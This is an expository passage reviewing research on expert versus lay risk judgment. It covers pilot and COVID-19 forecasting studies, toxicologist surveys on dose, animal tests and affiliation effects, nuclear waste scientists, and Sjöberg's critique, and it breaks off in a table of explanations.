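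Thomson and colleagues suggest that training misled the beginners. Instructors discuss the possible causes of accidents about equally, including extremely rare ones, so trainees may come to think they are equally common. Experienced pilots also receive reports on real accidents. After each accident, a regional committee investigates the causes at the site and sends its findings to every unit, where pilots discuss them.

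The pilots and trainees also chose between a cautious and a risky action in five imaginary situations, such as whether to fly out of the way to pick up casualties after a generator had failed. Participants with more flight hours chose the risky action more often (correlation 0.42 across both groups). The researchers suspect overconfidence, but the same flight may be safer with a skilled pilot than with a beginner, so the pilots' choices could have been reasonable. The study had no data on how such flights turn out, which could settle the question.

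### When experience improves accuracy

Bolger and Wright proposed in 1994 that experts judge well when two conditions hold. The task must resemble their real work, including the way they have to express the answer, and it must be learnable, meaning that they have relevant data or get usable feedback on past judgments. Experts performed well in six of the studies Bolger and Wright reviewed and poorly in nine.

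Later work on expertise in general reached similar conclusions. Kahneman and Klein came from two schools of psychology that often disagreed, one known for documenting errors in judgment and the other for studying skilled professionals at work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* also lists immediate and accurate feedback as a requirement, and cites a 1992 paper by Shanteau, among others, for the point that feedback helps only if the task is predictable. A task can be predictable in this sense even if individual outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where good moves raise the chance of winning although a good player still loses many hands.

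Weather forecasting meets these conditions unusually well. American forecasters state the chance of rain as a number and soon learn whether it rained. They also have a lot of data, including output from statistical models. In 1985 Murphy and Brown found that for some kinds of weather, the official forecasts were more accurate than those produced by the available statistical methods alone.

Frequent feedback exposes mistakes quickly. Suppose a forecaster announces a 70 percent chance of rain on fifty days and it rains on only 25. If the true chance had been 70 percent each day, the probability of so few rainy days would have been less than 1 percent. The forecaster can learn within months that the forecasts are too high.

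An engineer who estimates the chance of a once-in-a-century accident has no such check, because even decades without an accident at one facility are weak evidence about which estimate is right. At one accident a century, the facility would take about 5,000 years to have fifty.

People don't learn from feedback they ignore, even when it is frequent. Wagenaar and Keren found in 1986 that blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, were no better calibrated than laypeople about how often certain hands come up. The dealers had no reason to keep track. Feedback can also mislead people whose own actions affect the result. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn gave the example of a busy waiter who predicts which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. They then leave small tips, and the waiter concludes that the predictions were right. Weather forecasters don't have this problem,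 because their forecasts don't affect the weather. Acting on a judgment can also prevent feedback altogether, since someone who declares a factory dangerous and has it closed will never learn whether it would have exploded.

Thomson and colleagues argue that people can also learn about rare accidents from investigations, which give every pilot detailed information about each accident. Unlike the chance of rain, the chance that an aircraft's hydraulic system will fail also stays about the same for years. The argument works well for helicopters, because many fly and their accidents can be counted together. But investigators' reports mainly explain how accidents happen, and a pilot who wants to know how often they happen also needs to know how many flights ended safely.

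Experts may also have an advantage even when they haven't seen many similar events. Rae and Alexander think expert judgment plausibly deserves special weight where experts understand the local causes well, as when an engineer calculates whether a structure will hold a load. They expect the advantage to shrink as more of the outcome depends on matters outside the expert's field. Climate scientists, for example, can estimate how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature, but predicting how governments will respond is a very different task.

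### Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts in fields such as epidemiology and statistics, along with 2,086 British laypeople, for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). Each participant made four numerical predictions about the effects of COVID-19 by the end of the year, and for each gave a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the true answer. If a person is well calibrated, about three out of four such ranges will contain it.

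The experts' predictions were more accurate and better calibrated than the laypeople's, even when the researchers compared the experts only with the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test. Skill with numbers is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the experts still greatly underestimated how large the pandemic would become.

*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a similar result from a British social media survey in March 2020. Healthcare workers made better predictions than other people, but respondents as a whole seriously underestimated the pandemic's scale, impact and duration. This is weaker evidence than the work of Recchia and colleagues, because most healthcare workers are not epidemiologists and social media respondents are not a random sample.

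These results make Rowe and Wright's second conclusion too pessimistic. There is now some evidence that experts are more accurate than laypeople, from the COVID-19 surveys and, more weakly, from the underwriters. Their warning about unmatched groups still applies, because the numeracy comparison does not control for other differences between experts and laypeople. Although the experts were more accurate, they still made the same errors as laypeople. Underwriters and laypeople both overestimated the chance of death, and experts and laypeople both made pandemic forecasts that were far too low.

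The pandemic result is also hard to explain by feedback alone, because no epidemiologist had practiced on a long series of similar pandemics. The experts may have done better because they understood how infections spread, the kind of causal knowledge Rae and Alexander describe. But the size of the pandemic also depended on what governments and the public did, and knowing how a virus spreads helps much less in predicting that.

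## Toxicologists and the public on chemicals

Toxicologists study how substances harm living things, so they have the kind of causal knowledge that may have helped epidemiologists forecast the pandemic. But they usually lack feedback. A cancer can appear decades after the exposure that caused it, and a doctor often cannot identify that exposure. Surveys of toxicologists can therefore show how far training improves judgment when experience offers few corrections.

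In the first of these surveys, from 1988, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (*Intuitive Toxicology*) gave the same questionnaire to 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. They had spent almost a year working on questions that were neither too technical for laypeople nor too crude for specialists. In 1993 Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) mailed a similar survey to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology and compared the 150 replies with telephone interviews of a representative sample of 1,506 Canadians. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues received replies from 312 of the 857 members of the British Toxicology Society but did not survey the British public.

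Only about a third of the Canadian and British toxicologists replied, and those with strong opinions about chemicals may have been more likely to reply. The experts and laypeople also differed in sex and general education, not only in training. Of the Canadian toxicologists who replied, 77 percent were men and 71 percent had a PhD or a medical degree. General education probably explains little of the gap in their answers, though, because college-educated American laypeople answered only slightly more like toxicologists than other laypeople did.

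### Dose and response

A basic principle of toxicology, "the dose makes the poison", means that any substance is harmful in a large enough amount. A dose-response relationship describes how the chance or severity of harm changes with the amount. Suppose heavy exposure to a solvent gives cancer to 1 worker in 10. If the risk is proportional to the dose, someone exposed to a thousandth as much has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting cancer from it. If the solvent has a threshold, meaning a dose below which it does no harm, the chance may be zero.

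Toxicologists disagree about whether carcinogens have a threshold dose. Among British toxicologists, 76 percent thought that carcinogens that do not damage genetic material have one, but only 32 percent thought so for carcinogens that do. Stahlmann and Horvath (2015), in *Risks, risk assessment and risk competence in toxicology*, also note that scientists often dispute thresholds at low exposures. Whether or not there is a threshold, a very small dose of a carcinogen is very unlikely to cause cancer.

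Most toxicologists recognized that exposure to a carcinogen does not make cancer likely. In all, 83 percent of the toxicologists in the Canadian survey and 91 percent of the British toxicologists disagreed that a person exposed to a chemical that can cause cancer will probably get cancer some day. In the United States, fewer than half of the Portland residents, and fewer than a quarter of a later national sample, recognized that such exposure does not make cancer likely. Slovic (2009), in *The Psychology of Risk*, reports that 60 to 75 percent of people across numerous studies believe it probably leads to cancer.

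Whether exposure to a carcinogen probably leads to cancer is one of the few questions on which researchers can say that experts are right without first counting deaths. Most of the Canadian and British toxicologists agreed that fruits and vegetables contain natural carcinogens. If exposure probably led to cancer, most people who eat vegetables would get it.

The statement doesn't mention a dose, so some laypeople may have been thinking of a worker who breathes fumes for years. But the American researchers also asked about a chemical with a 1 in 10 million lifetime risk of cancer, and 30 percent of the public did not agree that this was too small to worry about. If everyone in a country of 250 million people faced that risk, about 25 of them would get cancer from it in their lifetimes. Someone might object morally to a company imposing the risk on others, but it is far too small to matter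 to any one person's health.

Neil and colleagues found that the public recognized the importance of dose for prescription drugs but tended to sort chemicals in general into safe and dangerous. The researchers suggest that people think of carcinogens as a kind of contamination that any contact can pass on. Slovic links this to the sociologist Kai Erikson's account of chemical and radiation accidents, after which invisible contaminants remain in the landscape and the body and no one ever declares the danger over. If this is how people think, a lesson on dose may not change their minds, because they already know the principle and don't believe it applies.

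Knowledge of dose probably does not explain the whole gap between the groups. For 36 of 38 hazards, the Canadian public was more likely than the toxicologists to call the risk high, and the list included crime, AIDS and other risks that have little to do with toxicology. But both groups ranked cigarette smoking first.

### Disagreement over animal tests

Toxicologists cannot test suspected carcinogens on people, so they often give large doses to rats and mice and look for tumors. Respondents to the Canadian and British surveys judged whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals is enough to be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans.

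| Group | Animals reliably predict human reactions: agree | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans: agree |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian public | 60% | 82% |
| Canadian toxicologists | 66% | 51% |
| British toxicologists | 48% | 35% |

The Canadian public trusted animal tests more when the tests found cancer, while both groups of toxicologists trusted them less. According to *Advancing the One Health Framework in EU Plant Protection Product Regulation*, a 2025 review, 41 percent of American toxicologists agreed with the cancer statement and 58 percent disagreed.

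Someone can trust a test in general and doubt its positive results without being inconsistent. For example, if 100 of 1,000 chemicals cause cancer in people, a test might correctly flag 90 of them but also flag 200 of the 900 harmless ones. The test would be right about 790 of the 1,000 chemicals, yet only 31 percent of those it flagged would cause cancer in people.

Many toxicologists believe that animal tests raise false alarms. Among British toxicologists, 86 percent agreed that these tests overestimate human risk because some tumors result from cell damage or other effects that occur only at high doses. A positive result caused by such an effect would be poor evidence of the risk to people exposed to tiny amounts. The surveys cannot show whether this skepticism is justified. The toxicologists' opinions are also hard to reconcile. Of the British, 67 percent said that experts can make reasonably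 accurate numerical estimates of the health risks from chemicals in the environment, but only 30 percent thought that animal studies let scientists determine accurately how much of a chemical it takes to harm a person. Slovic and colleagues say they do not understand the reason for this inconsistency.

The toxicologists also disagreed about what animal studies had found. The Canadian and British surveys included a one-page summary of US National Toxicology Program research on bromoethane, a chemical used to make other chemicals, which the summary called "Chemical B". The program had run four two-year studies, one each on male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice. In each study, groups of about fifty animals breathed air containing either no bromoethane or one of three concentrations of it. Respondents rated each study as showing clear, some, equivocal, no or inadequate evidence of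 cancer. The researchers compared these ratings with those of the program's expert panel.

| Study | Panel's verdict | Canadian toxicologists who agreed | British toxicologists who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male rats | Some evidence | 34.7% | 46.8% |
| Female rats | Equivocal evidence | 26.7% | 32.1% |
| Male mice | Equivocal evidence | 26.0% | 27.9% |
| Female mice | Clear evidence | 56.0% | 70.5% |

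Only eight of the 150 Canadians matched the panel on all four studies, and so did only eight of the 312 Britons. (The Canadian paper's text gives 22 percent as the match for male rats, but its table shows that 22 percent chose "clear evidence" and 34.7 percent chose the panel's answer.)

The tumor counts help explain the pattern. None of the 50 unexposed female mice developed uterine tumors, compared with 27 of the 48 at the highest concentration, so it is surprising that more toxicologists did not call this clear evidence. The results for male rats were harder to interpret. Twenty percent of the unexposed rats had adrenal tumors, compared with 51 percent at the lowest concentration, 39 percent at the middle one and 46 percent at the highest. Exposed rats had more tumors, but the rate did not rise steadily with the dose, and toxicologists would normally expect it to.

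The figure of eight out of 150 makes the toxicologists look worse than they were, because matching the panel on all four studies is difficult. Even toxicologists with a 70 percent chance of matching on each study would match on all four only 24 percent of the time. The researchers also chose this chemical because its data were hard to interpret. The comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy, since the panel's verdicts are also expert judgments.

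Still, people with the same data and definitions disagreed a lot about individual studies, and not only because some toxicologists played down the danger. For the male mice, 59 percent of the Canadians and 64 percent of the Britons saw stronger evidence of cancer than the panel did.

### Sex, worldview and technical judgment

If toxicologists disagree about the same data, personal characteristics might influence how they read it. Women in the Canadian and British surveys generally rated hazards as riskier than men did. In Britain, women were more likely than men to call 27 of the 29 hazards a moderate or high risk, and the gap was especially large for nuclear waste and nuclear power. Training in toxicology evidently does not remove this difference, which also exists in the general public, but the surveys cannot show whether the men's or the women's ratings were more accurate.

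Worldviews had a weaker connection with risk ratings. The Canadian researchers averaged each toxicologist's ratings of all 38 hazards. Toxicologists with higher averages were more likely to agree that people in authority tend to abuse their power (correlation 0.25) and that more equal treatment would reduce the country's problems (0.20). These correlations account for only 4 to 6 percent of the variation. Although the toxicologists worried less than the public, higher average ratings were associated with much the same attitudes in both groups. Across the 26 statements that both groups answered, the toxicologists' correlations between agreement and average risk rating had a 0.84 correlation with the public's.

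There is less evidence that sex or worldview affects how toxicologists read data. Slovic and colleagues combined each Canadian's answers on the four bromoethane studies into one score and found four survey answers that predicted it, together accounting for 16 percent of the variation. Women tended to see stronger evidence of cancer, as did respondents who saw a high risk in nuclear power, those who saw a high risk in another chemical, and those who disagreed that people in authority tend to abuse their power.

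These results are not very convincing. With around seventy possible predictors, three or four would be likely to pass a standard significance test by chance. The result about authority also goes the opposite way from the one for risk ratings. Canadians who distrusted authority rated hazards as riskier overall but judged the evidence that bromoethane causes cancer to be weaker.

The British survey had twice as many respondents, and neither sex nor any of the worldview statements is on its list of characteristics associated with seeing stronger evidence. Seeing stronger evidence correlated most strongly (0.28) with believing that such animal studies allow reliable judgments about humans. Toxicologists with more years of experimental work, and those who often worked with animals, also tended to see stronger evidence. So professional experience and beliefs about method may explain part of the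 disagreement, though these correlations are small too.

Answers to a separate question about a rubber additive that contaminates baby bottle nipples show how technical opinions and values can mix. Three-quarters of the Canadian toxicologists rated the additive's toxicity as low or moderate, but only 25 percent agreed that its presence in the nipples was acceptable, and 49 percent disagreed. Someone could reasonably think the chemical is probably harmless and still object to giving it to babies.

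### Toxicologists in industry, universities and government

All three surveys found that toxicologists' views varied with their affiliation. Those who worked for industry were the least likely to agree that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, it also causes cancer in humans.

| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
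| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

The 27-point gap between industry and university toxicologists in the United States is hard to attribute to chance, but the Canadian and British gaps could be due to chance. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 members each, so the 16-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points. In Britain, about 116 respondents worked mainly in industry and 82 in universities, so the gap of less than 10 points has a standard error of about 7. Slovic and colleagues overstate the British result when they write that industry toxicologists were "much more likely" than others to reject the statement. The better evidence for an affiliation effect is that the difference goes in the same direction in all three countries.

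In Canada, 68 percent of industry toxicologists agreed that animal tests reliably predict human reactions, about the same as in the other groups. When the statement was about cancer, agreement fell by 26 points among industry toxicologists and 13 points among university toxicologists. In Britain, it fell by 22 points in industry and rose by 2 points in universities. This looks like selective skepticism, since industry toxicologists became most doubtful about the test results that would be most expensive for their employers. But they may also have seen more false alarms, because they do more product testing.

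Slovic and colleagues warn that they could not separate the effect of employment from many other differences between the groups. The Canadian academics did more research and worked more with animals and cell cultures, while industry toxicologists had more experience with human subjects and with managing risks. In the British groups, women made up 38 percent of the academics but only 23 percent of the industry toxicologists, and women were more likely to agree with the statement about cancer. But even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to agree, the difference in sex ratio would explain only about 3 points of the 10-point British gap.

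The British academics were also much more likely than industry toxicologists to call alcohol and suntanning a moderate or high risk. Few toxicologists can have had a professional reason to defend suntanning, so the wish to defend an employer's products probably doesn't explain all of these answers. The groups may also differ in how worried they are about risks in general. The surveys questioned each person only once, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from who chooses each job and how much from the job itself.

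Neil and colleagues called the American difference an "affiliation bias", but the difference does not show which group was biased. A regulator who hears from only one of these groups will still get a misleading idea of how much toxicologists agree.

### Feelings about a harmless dose

In their 2003 paper on risk as feelings, Slovic and colleagues describe a test of whether toxicologists rely on the affect heuristic. Members of the British Toxicology Society rated the risks and benefits of various hazards. Like laypeople, they tended to see little benefit in the things they considered risky, and this tendency was linked to how good or bad they felt about the hazards.

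In the other test, the toxicologists first gave quick, intuitive ratings of 30 items, including benzene, aspirin, secondhand smoke and dioxin in food, on a scale from bad to good. They then rated the risk of a very small exposure to each one, defined as less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would begin to be concerned. The researchers calculated the correlation between each person's two sets of ratings across the 30 items.

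Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 gave higher risk ratings to the chemicals they disliked. If they had considered all these exposures equally harmless, their risk ratings would have been uniformly low and unrelated to their feelings. The median correlation was −0.50, so for a typical toxicologist, the good-or-bad ratings accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the risk ratings. Toxicologists who saw the least benefit in risky things in the first test also tended to show a stronger connection between feelings and risk ratings in this one.

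Differences in potency, meaning how small an amount of a chemical does harm, would be a weak defense of these ratings because the question already allows for them. Suppose regulators become concerned about one chemical at 1 milligram a day and about another at 1,000 milligrams a day. The question is then about less than 0.01 milligrams a day of the first, more potent chemical and less than 10 milligrams a day of the second.

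A better defense is that the dose-response relationship differs between substances. Suppose regulators start to worry about a carcinogen that damages genetic material when the lifetime risk reaches 1 in 100,000. If risk is proportional to dose, a hundredth of that exposure still carries a risk of 1 in 10 million, while a hundredth of the worrying dose of a drug with a threshold may carry no risk at all. Most British toxicologists doubted that carcinogens of this kind have a threshold, so they had a reason to rate them as riskier than aspirin even at tiny doses. But this justifies only a very small difference in risk, 1 in 10 million, which is a level of risk that nearly a third of the American public would not dismiss.

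Toxicologists may also think that regulators are more likely to be wrong about some chemicals than about others. If a limit might turn out to be hundreds of times too high, keeping exposure to a hundredth of it is not completely reassuring. Such a large error is more plausible for a poorly studied pollutant than for aspirin, which doctors have given to people for over a century.

The correlation does not show how large the differences in judged risk were. Someone who rated every exposure between 1.0 and 1.2 on a hundred-point scale could still have a correlation of −0.50. Slovic and colleagues say judged risk was high for strongly disliked chemicals, but they report no average ratings. They also measured the toxicologists' feelings without changing them, so the correlation does not show that feelings affected the risk ratings. A toxicologist's quick rating of dioxin as bad may summarize years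 of reading about it, and that reading may also lead to a higher risk rating.

The result is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the experiment on clinicians and the violent patient, in which the researchers changed only the wording. It shows that toxicologists' opinions of a chemical affect, or at least correlate with, their judgments about doses that ought to be trivial. About three-quarters of the British toxicologists believed in thresholds for carcinogens that do not damage genetic material. Researchers could repeat the test with only these chemicals. If those toxicologists still rated the ones they disliked as riskier at a hundredth of the regulatory level, it would be much harder to defend their judgment as knowledge.

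Some toxicologists were cautious about tiny doses when asked about their own lives. Of the British toxicologists, 28 percent said they would not drink their tap water if it contained a carcinogen at levels below regulatory concern. Their refusal may be emotional, but it could also be sensible for someone who can easily buy bottled water.

### Recent European surveys

Toxicologists have more alternatives to animal tests now than they did in the 1990s. Bearth, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century*, surveyed the public in German-speaking Switzerland and professional risk assessors across Europe about tests on live animals, tests on cells or tissues outside the body, and computer predictions. They found that risk assessors may be reluctant to adopt the alternatives partly because they associate them with greater uncertainty, in addition to any scientific or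 regulatory obstacles.

This may be consistent with the earlier doubts about animal tests. A risk assessor may prefer a method with well-known faults over one with less well-known faults. But familiarity could also make a poor test seem more reliable than it is.

In a 2019 article on what they call chemophobia, Michael Siegrist and Angela Bearth reported that nearly 40 percent of Europeans wanted to live in a world without chemicals, which is impossible because everything is made of chemicals. According to Technology Networks, they attribute such attitudes partly to the beliefs that natural things are safer and that a trace of poison contaminates whatever it touches. They do not think ignorance is the only reason people dislike synthetic chemicals.

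The public appears less alarmed when survey questions are more moderate. *Chemical Exposure* cites a European Union survey in which 65 percent of respondents were concerned about exposure to chemicals in daily life, but this figure includes people who were only "a little" concerned. Forty-nine percent tended to consider consumer products containing chemicals safe, and 46 percent tended not to.

*Risikobarometer 2024* (2024), from the Austrian government's health and food safety agency (AGES), compares the risk judgments of the public and several occupational groups with those of the agency's own experts. Poor diet or overeating came first on the agency's list of the ten risks that worry Austrians and sugar came second, both ahead of the environmental effects of pesticides. AGES explains that its experts become concerned about a contaminant or an approved pesticide in food when the amount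 exceeds a limit, taking account of concentration and exposure, and do not regard its mere presence as a serious risk. This follows the principle that the dose makes the poison, but it relies on the limits being right.

Specialists disagree about how well regulators protect the public. In 2020 the European Commission proposed a strategy for a "toxic-free environment". Scientists at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment criticized it harshly, claiming that toxicological risks from chemicals were already minimal and optimally regulated. *Reasons for Reinforcing the Regulation of Chemicals in Europe* (Millstone and Clausing, 2023) defended the Commission's plan. Erik Millstone works at a university and Peter Clausing at the Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against pesticides. The experts who called the risks minimal worked for a government institute, not for industry, and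 at least one of their critics also had an employer with a position to defend.

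## Nuclear waste scientists, their employers and their politics

Toxicologists' views of animal tests varied with their employers, but most of the groups compared were small. Surveys about nuclear waste have included more scientists. For *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (1991), Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 1,513 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general scientific society, and 1,011 replied. All lived in Colorado or New Mexico, which had large federal nuclear facilities and bitter disputes about waste. They worked in physics, chemistry, geology, engineering, biology or medicine. Few can have specialized in nuclear waste, so most were not experts on the hazard itself.

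The researchers put the same questions to members of the public, the Sierra Club (an environmental organization), business associations and the two state legislatures. Respondents rated several stages of waste management from "extreme risk" to "no risk". They also answered three true-or-false questions about radiation, such as whether the body can repair tissue damaged by it.

| Group | Transport poses extreme risk or a lot of risk | Permanent storage poses extreme risk or a lot of risk | Radiation questions answered correctly, out of 3 |
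|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club members | 71% | 69% | 1.35 |
| General public | 65% | 56% | 0.87 |
| Business association members | 37% | 35% | 1.46 |
| Scientists | 28% | 25% | 2.27 |
| State legislators | 27% | 27% | 1.41 |

Within every group, people who knew more about radiation tended to see less risk in nuclear waste. But knowledge can't explain most of the differences between the groups. Business people and Sierra Club members had similar scores on the radiation test, yet Sierra Club members were about twice as likely to see a high risk. The legislators saw as little risk as the scientists, although they scored slightly below 1.5, the average expected from guessing.

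The researchers also asked how likely people would be to change their minds if a neutral source reported that the risks were greater, or smaller, than they had believed. Among scientists, 81 percent said they would probably change their view if the source reported greater risks, and 74 percent if it reported smaller ones. The gap was much wider for the public (70 and 53 percent) and for Sierra Club members (80 and 53 percent). One scientist explained in the margin that underestimating a risk does more harm than overestimating it. That is a good reason to act cautiously, but it doesn't justify treating equally reliable evidence differently when estimating the size of the risk.

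### Field, employer and politics

In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith compared 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same ones. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general, wanted stricter environmental management, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people without their consent.

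Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government tended to see more nuclear risk than those who worked for federal organizations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. These differences were statistically significant but not necessarily large. In a sample of about a thousand, split into two equal groups, a difference of only about six percentage points would have been significant.

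The contrast between federal and state employees is the most interesting because both groups work for governments. The waste in dispute came largely from federal programs, while state and local officials had to answer to the people living near it. Each group's opinions matched its employers' interests, although people who distrusted federal nuclear programs may also have avoided federal jobs.

Politics seemed to matter less. In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987), Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter argued that some elite groups' worries about nuclear energy were partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. Jenkins-Smith and his co-authors found that conservative legislators saw less risk in nuclear waste than liberal ones, but found no such relationship among scientists after adjusting for other opinions.

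Adjusting for the scientists' other opinions may have hidden part of the effect of politics. Those opinions included whether existing technology could make nuclear waste acceptably safe and whether the only solution was to stop producing it. If being liberal makes a scientist doubt the technology, and that doubt makes the waste seem riskier, adjusting for the doubt removes the effect the researchers were looking for. The result shows only that ideology added little predictive power once these closely related opinions were included.

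### Small doses of radiation

A later survey separated scientists' beliefs about facts from their views on policy. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) compared 872 scientists and engineers at four national laboratories with 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists' Action Network. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized nuclear programs since 1969. All respondents had a master's degree or a doctorate.

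The researchers asked whether the cancer risk from small doses of radiation was most likely to be proportional to the dose, absent below a threshold, or greater than proportional. A threshold was the most common answer in both groups, chosen by 70 percent of laboratory scientists and 48 percent of Union members. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2005 that the evidence increasingly favored proportionality, despite remaining uncertainties. By that standard, itself an expert judgment, the most common answer in both groups was wrong.

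The scientists then chose which relationship regulators should assume when setting safety standards. Among the laboratory scientists, 43 percent chose proportionality, their most common answer, while the Union members divided almost evenly between proportionality and the most alarming option. Excluding those who did not know, 53 percent of laboratory scientists and 50 percent of Union members wanted regulators to assume a more dangerous relationship than the one they thought most likely. Fewer than 1 percent of either group wanted regulators to assume a less dangerous one. Barke and his co-authors estimated that the choice might change public spending on nuclear cleanup and waste disposal by more than a trillion dollars.

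Laboratory scientists were at least as willing as the Union members to add a margin of safety. They also had more room to do so, because more of them started from the least alarming answer. The two groups already differed in their beliefs about the facts. Some of that gap may be due to field, since engineers made up 47 percent of the laboratory group and life scientists made up 29 percent of the Union group.

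Values helped predict who would add a large margin of safety. Scientists who favored a more equal society were more likely to want regulators to assume the most alarming relationship. Those who wanted experts to make technical decisions were less likely to add any margin. Whether a scientist was liberal or conservative made no significant difference. Scientists can reasonably use values to decide how cautious a standard should be. It would be more troubling if values had also shaped their beliefs about what radiation does, but the researchers modeled only the change between each person's two answers.

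### Men, women and the white male effect

Sex also predicts scientists' judgments of nuclear risk. In *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic studied members of the same scientific society in the same two states. Men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than women. Neither differences in scientific training nor attitudes to nature, technology or the ethics of imposing risks explained this gap. The effects of sex and field added together. For example, if women rated a risk half a point higher than men in the same field, and biologists rated it half a point higher than physicists of the same sex, female biologists would rate it a full point higher than male physicists.

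Surveys of the general public had found that women see more risk than men, but a national survey suggested that the usual explanations for this difference were incomplete. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) reported telephone interviews in which 1,512 Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards from "almost no health risk" to "high health risk". White men gave lower average ratings than white women for all 25. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. White men's tendency to see less risk than everyone else became known as the white male effect.

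A minority of the white men, 246 of 616, accounted for the group's unusually low ratings of risk. Flynn and his co-authors identified them by removing the men with the lowest average ratings, one at a time, until the rest matched everyone else in the survey. These 246 men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents. They also trusted authority more, with 63 percent trusting the experts who build, run and regulate nuclear power plants, compared with 40 percent of the others.

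The method makes the 246 men look more distinctive than they were. Removing the lowest scorers from any group with a low average will eventually raise the average to any chosen level, even if the group contains no separate type of person. Another 124 people, mostly white women, scored below the highest scorer among the 246. But the difference between white men and other people did not depend on separating out the 246, and remained almost as large after the researchers adjusted for education, income, politics and several other characteristics.

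Biology alone would not easily explain why the difference between men and women was so much smaller among nonwhite people. Flynn and his co-authors suggested that white men see less risk because they create, control and benefit from more of the technologies in question, while other people are more vulnerable and have less power. They acknowledged that their survey could not fully test this explanation. Their explanation would fit the finding that women scientists see more nuclear risk than men with similar training, but only if those women also have less control over nuclear technology or benefit less from it.

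If most nuclear specialists are well-educated white men who trust technical institutions, they may see little risk for reasons unrelated to their specialist knowledge. That possibility matters for any comparison between them and the public.

### Sjöberg's account of expert judgment

Lennart Sjöberg thought that the psychometric researchers had misunderstood both the public and the experts. In *Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts* (2004), he objected that they had called experts objective on the basis of a tiny sample in the Oregon study, which he put at 12 (other accounts give 15). He argued that experts usually see less risk than the public in their own area of responsibility, but that the same characteristics make a hazard seem risky to both groups.

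Sjöberg's survey on gene technology compared 49 Swedish experts with 469 members of the public. The experts viewed gene technology much more favorably, but their attitudes were related to their risk ratings in similar ways to the public's. Slovic's own Canadian survey supports Sjöberg, since toxicologists' worldviews were related to their risk ratings in much the same way as the public's were.

Some of Sjöberg's objections concern method. He argued that averaging makes the psychometric characteristics seem to explain more than they do, because they account for about 70 percent of the variation in average ratings but only about 20 percent of the variation in individual ones. He also argued that most of the "dread" questions measure how severe an accident would be rather than how people feel about it, and that researchers who later worked on the affect heuristic mistook a general attitude toward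 a technology for an emotion.

Another problem is that researchers often asked about "risk" without saying whose risk they meant. In *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (1992), Sjöberg reported that people rated the risk from alcohol as high in general but very small for themselves. An expert thinking of the whole population and a layperson thinking of their own family may therefore give different ratings without contradicting each other.

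The same paper describes a study in which 157 people rated 43 risks, from minor to deadly. Among the half who judged risks to people in general, average ratings of a risk's size correlated almost perfectly with ratings of its probability (0.97). The risk reduction they wanted correlated strongly with the severity of the consequences (0.81) but only weakly with the size of the risk (0.17). Someone may therefore agree with a nuclear engineer that an accident is very unlikely and still want much stricter precautions. These correlations are also based on averages across people, so Sjöberg's own objection applies to them.

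Averages can help explain why a society worries more about nuclear waste than about bicycles, but the objection to them is strong if the aim is to explain why one person fears nuclear waste more than a neighbor does. Sjöberg's claim that psychometric researchers consider experts objective fits some of their early conclusions but not Slovic's later work. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), Slovic wrote that emotion and worldviews influence scientists as well as the public, particularly when scientists are "working at the limits of their expertise".

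Sjöberg's most distinctive claim is that responsibility lowers experts' ratings of risk. He distinguished "promoters", who worry about the economic cost of reducing risks too drastically, from "protectors", such as doctors who warn people about illness. Both may be experts, but they have accepted different roles. In his Swedish data, nuclear specialists rated nuclear hazards low but radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in homes, about as high as the public did. If training in radiation simply made people less afraid of it, the specialists should have rated radon low too.

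The radon result does not show that responsibility caused the low nuclear ratings, however. Well-informed specialists might have concluded that radon in homes exposes people to more radiation than nuclear waste does. Sjöberg's explanation is harder to apply to the Canadian toxicologists, who saw less risk than the public even in crime and AIDS, which toxicologists do not manage. Responsibility may lower some ratings further, but it can't be the only reason experts see less risk.

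### Four explanations of the affiliation effect

Knowledge, self-selection, incentive and familiarity could each explain why experts with different employers judge a risk differently. Familiarity here means growing used to a hazard through routine contact, which can happen without learning anything new about how often it causes harm.

| Explanation | Prediction | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
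| Knowledge | The gap disappears among people who know equally much, and the better-informed group is closer to the truth | Detailed knowledge tests, and accident or health records |
| Self-selection | The gap exists before people start work and changes little afterward | Surveys that follow students into their careers |
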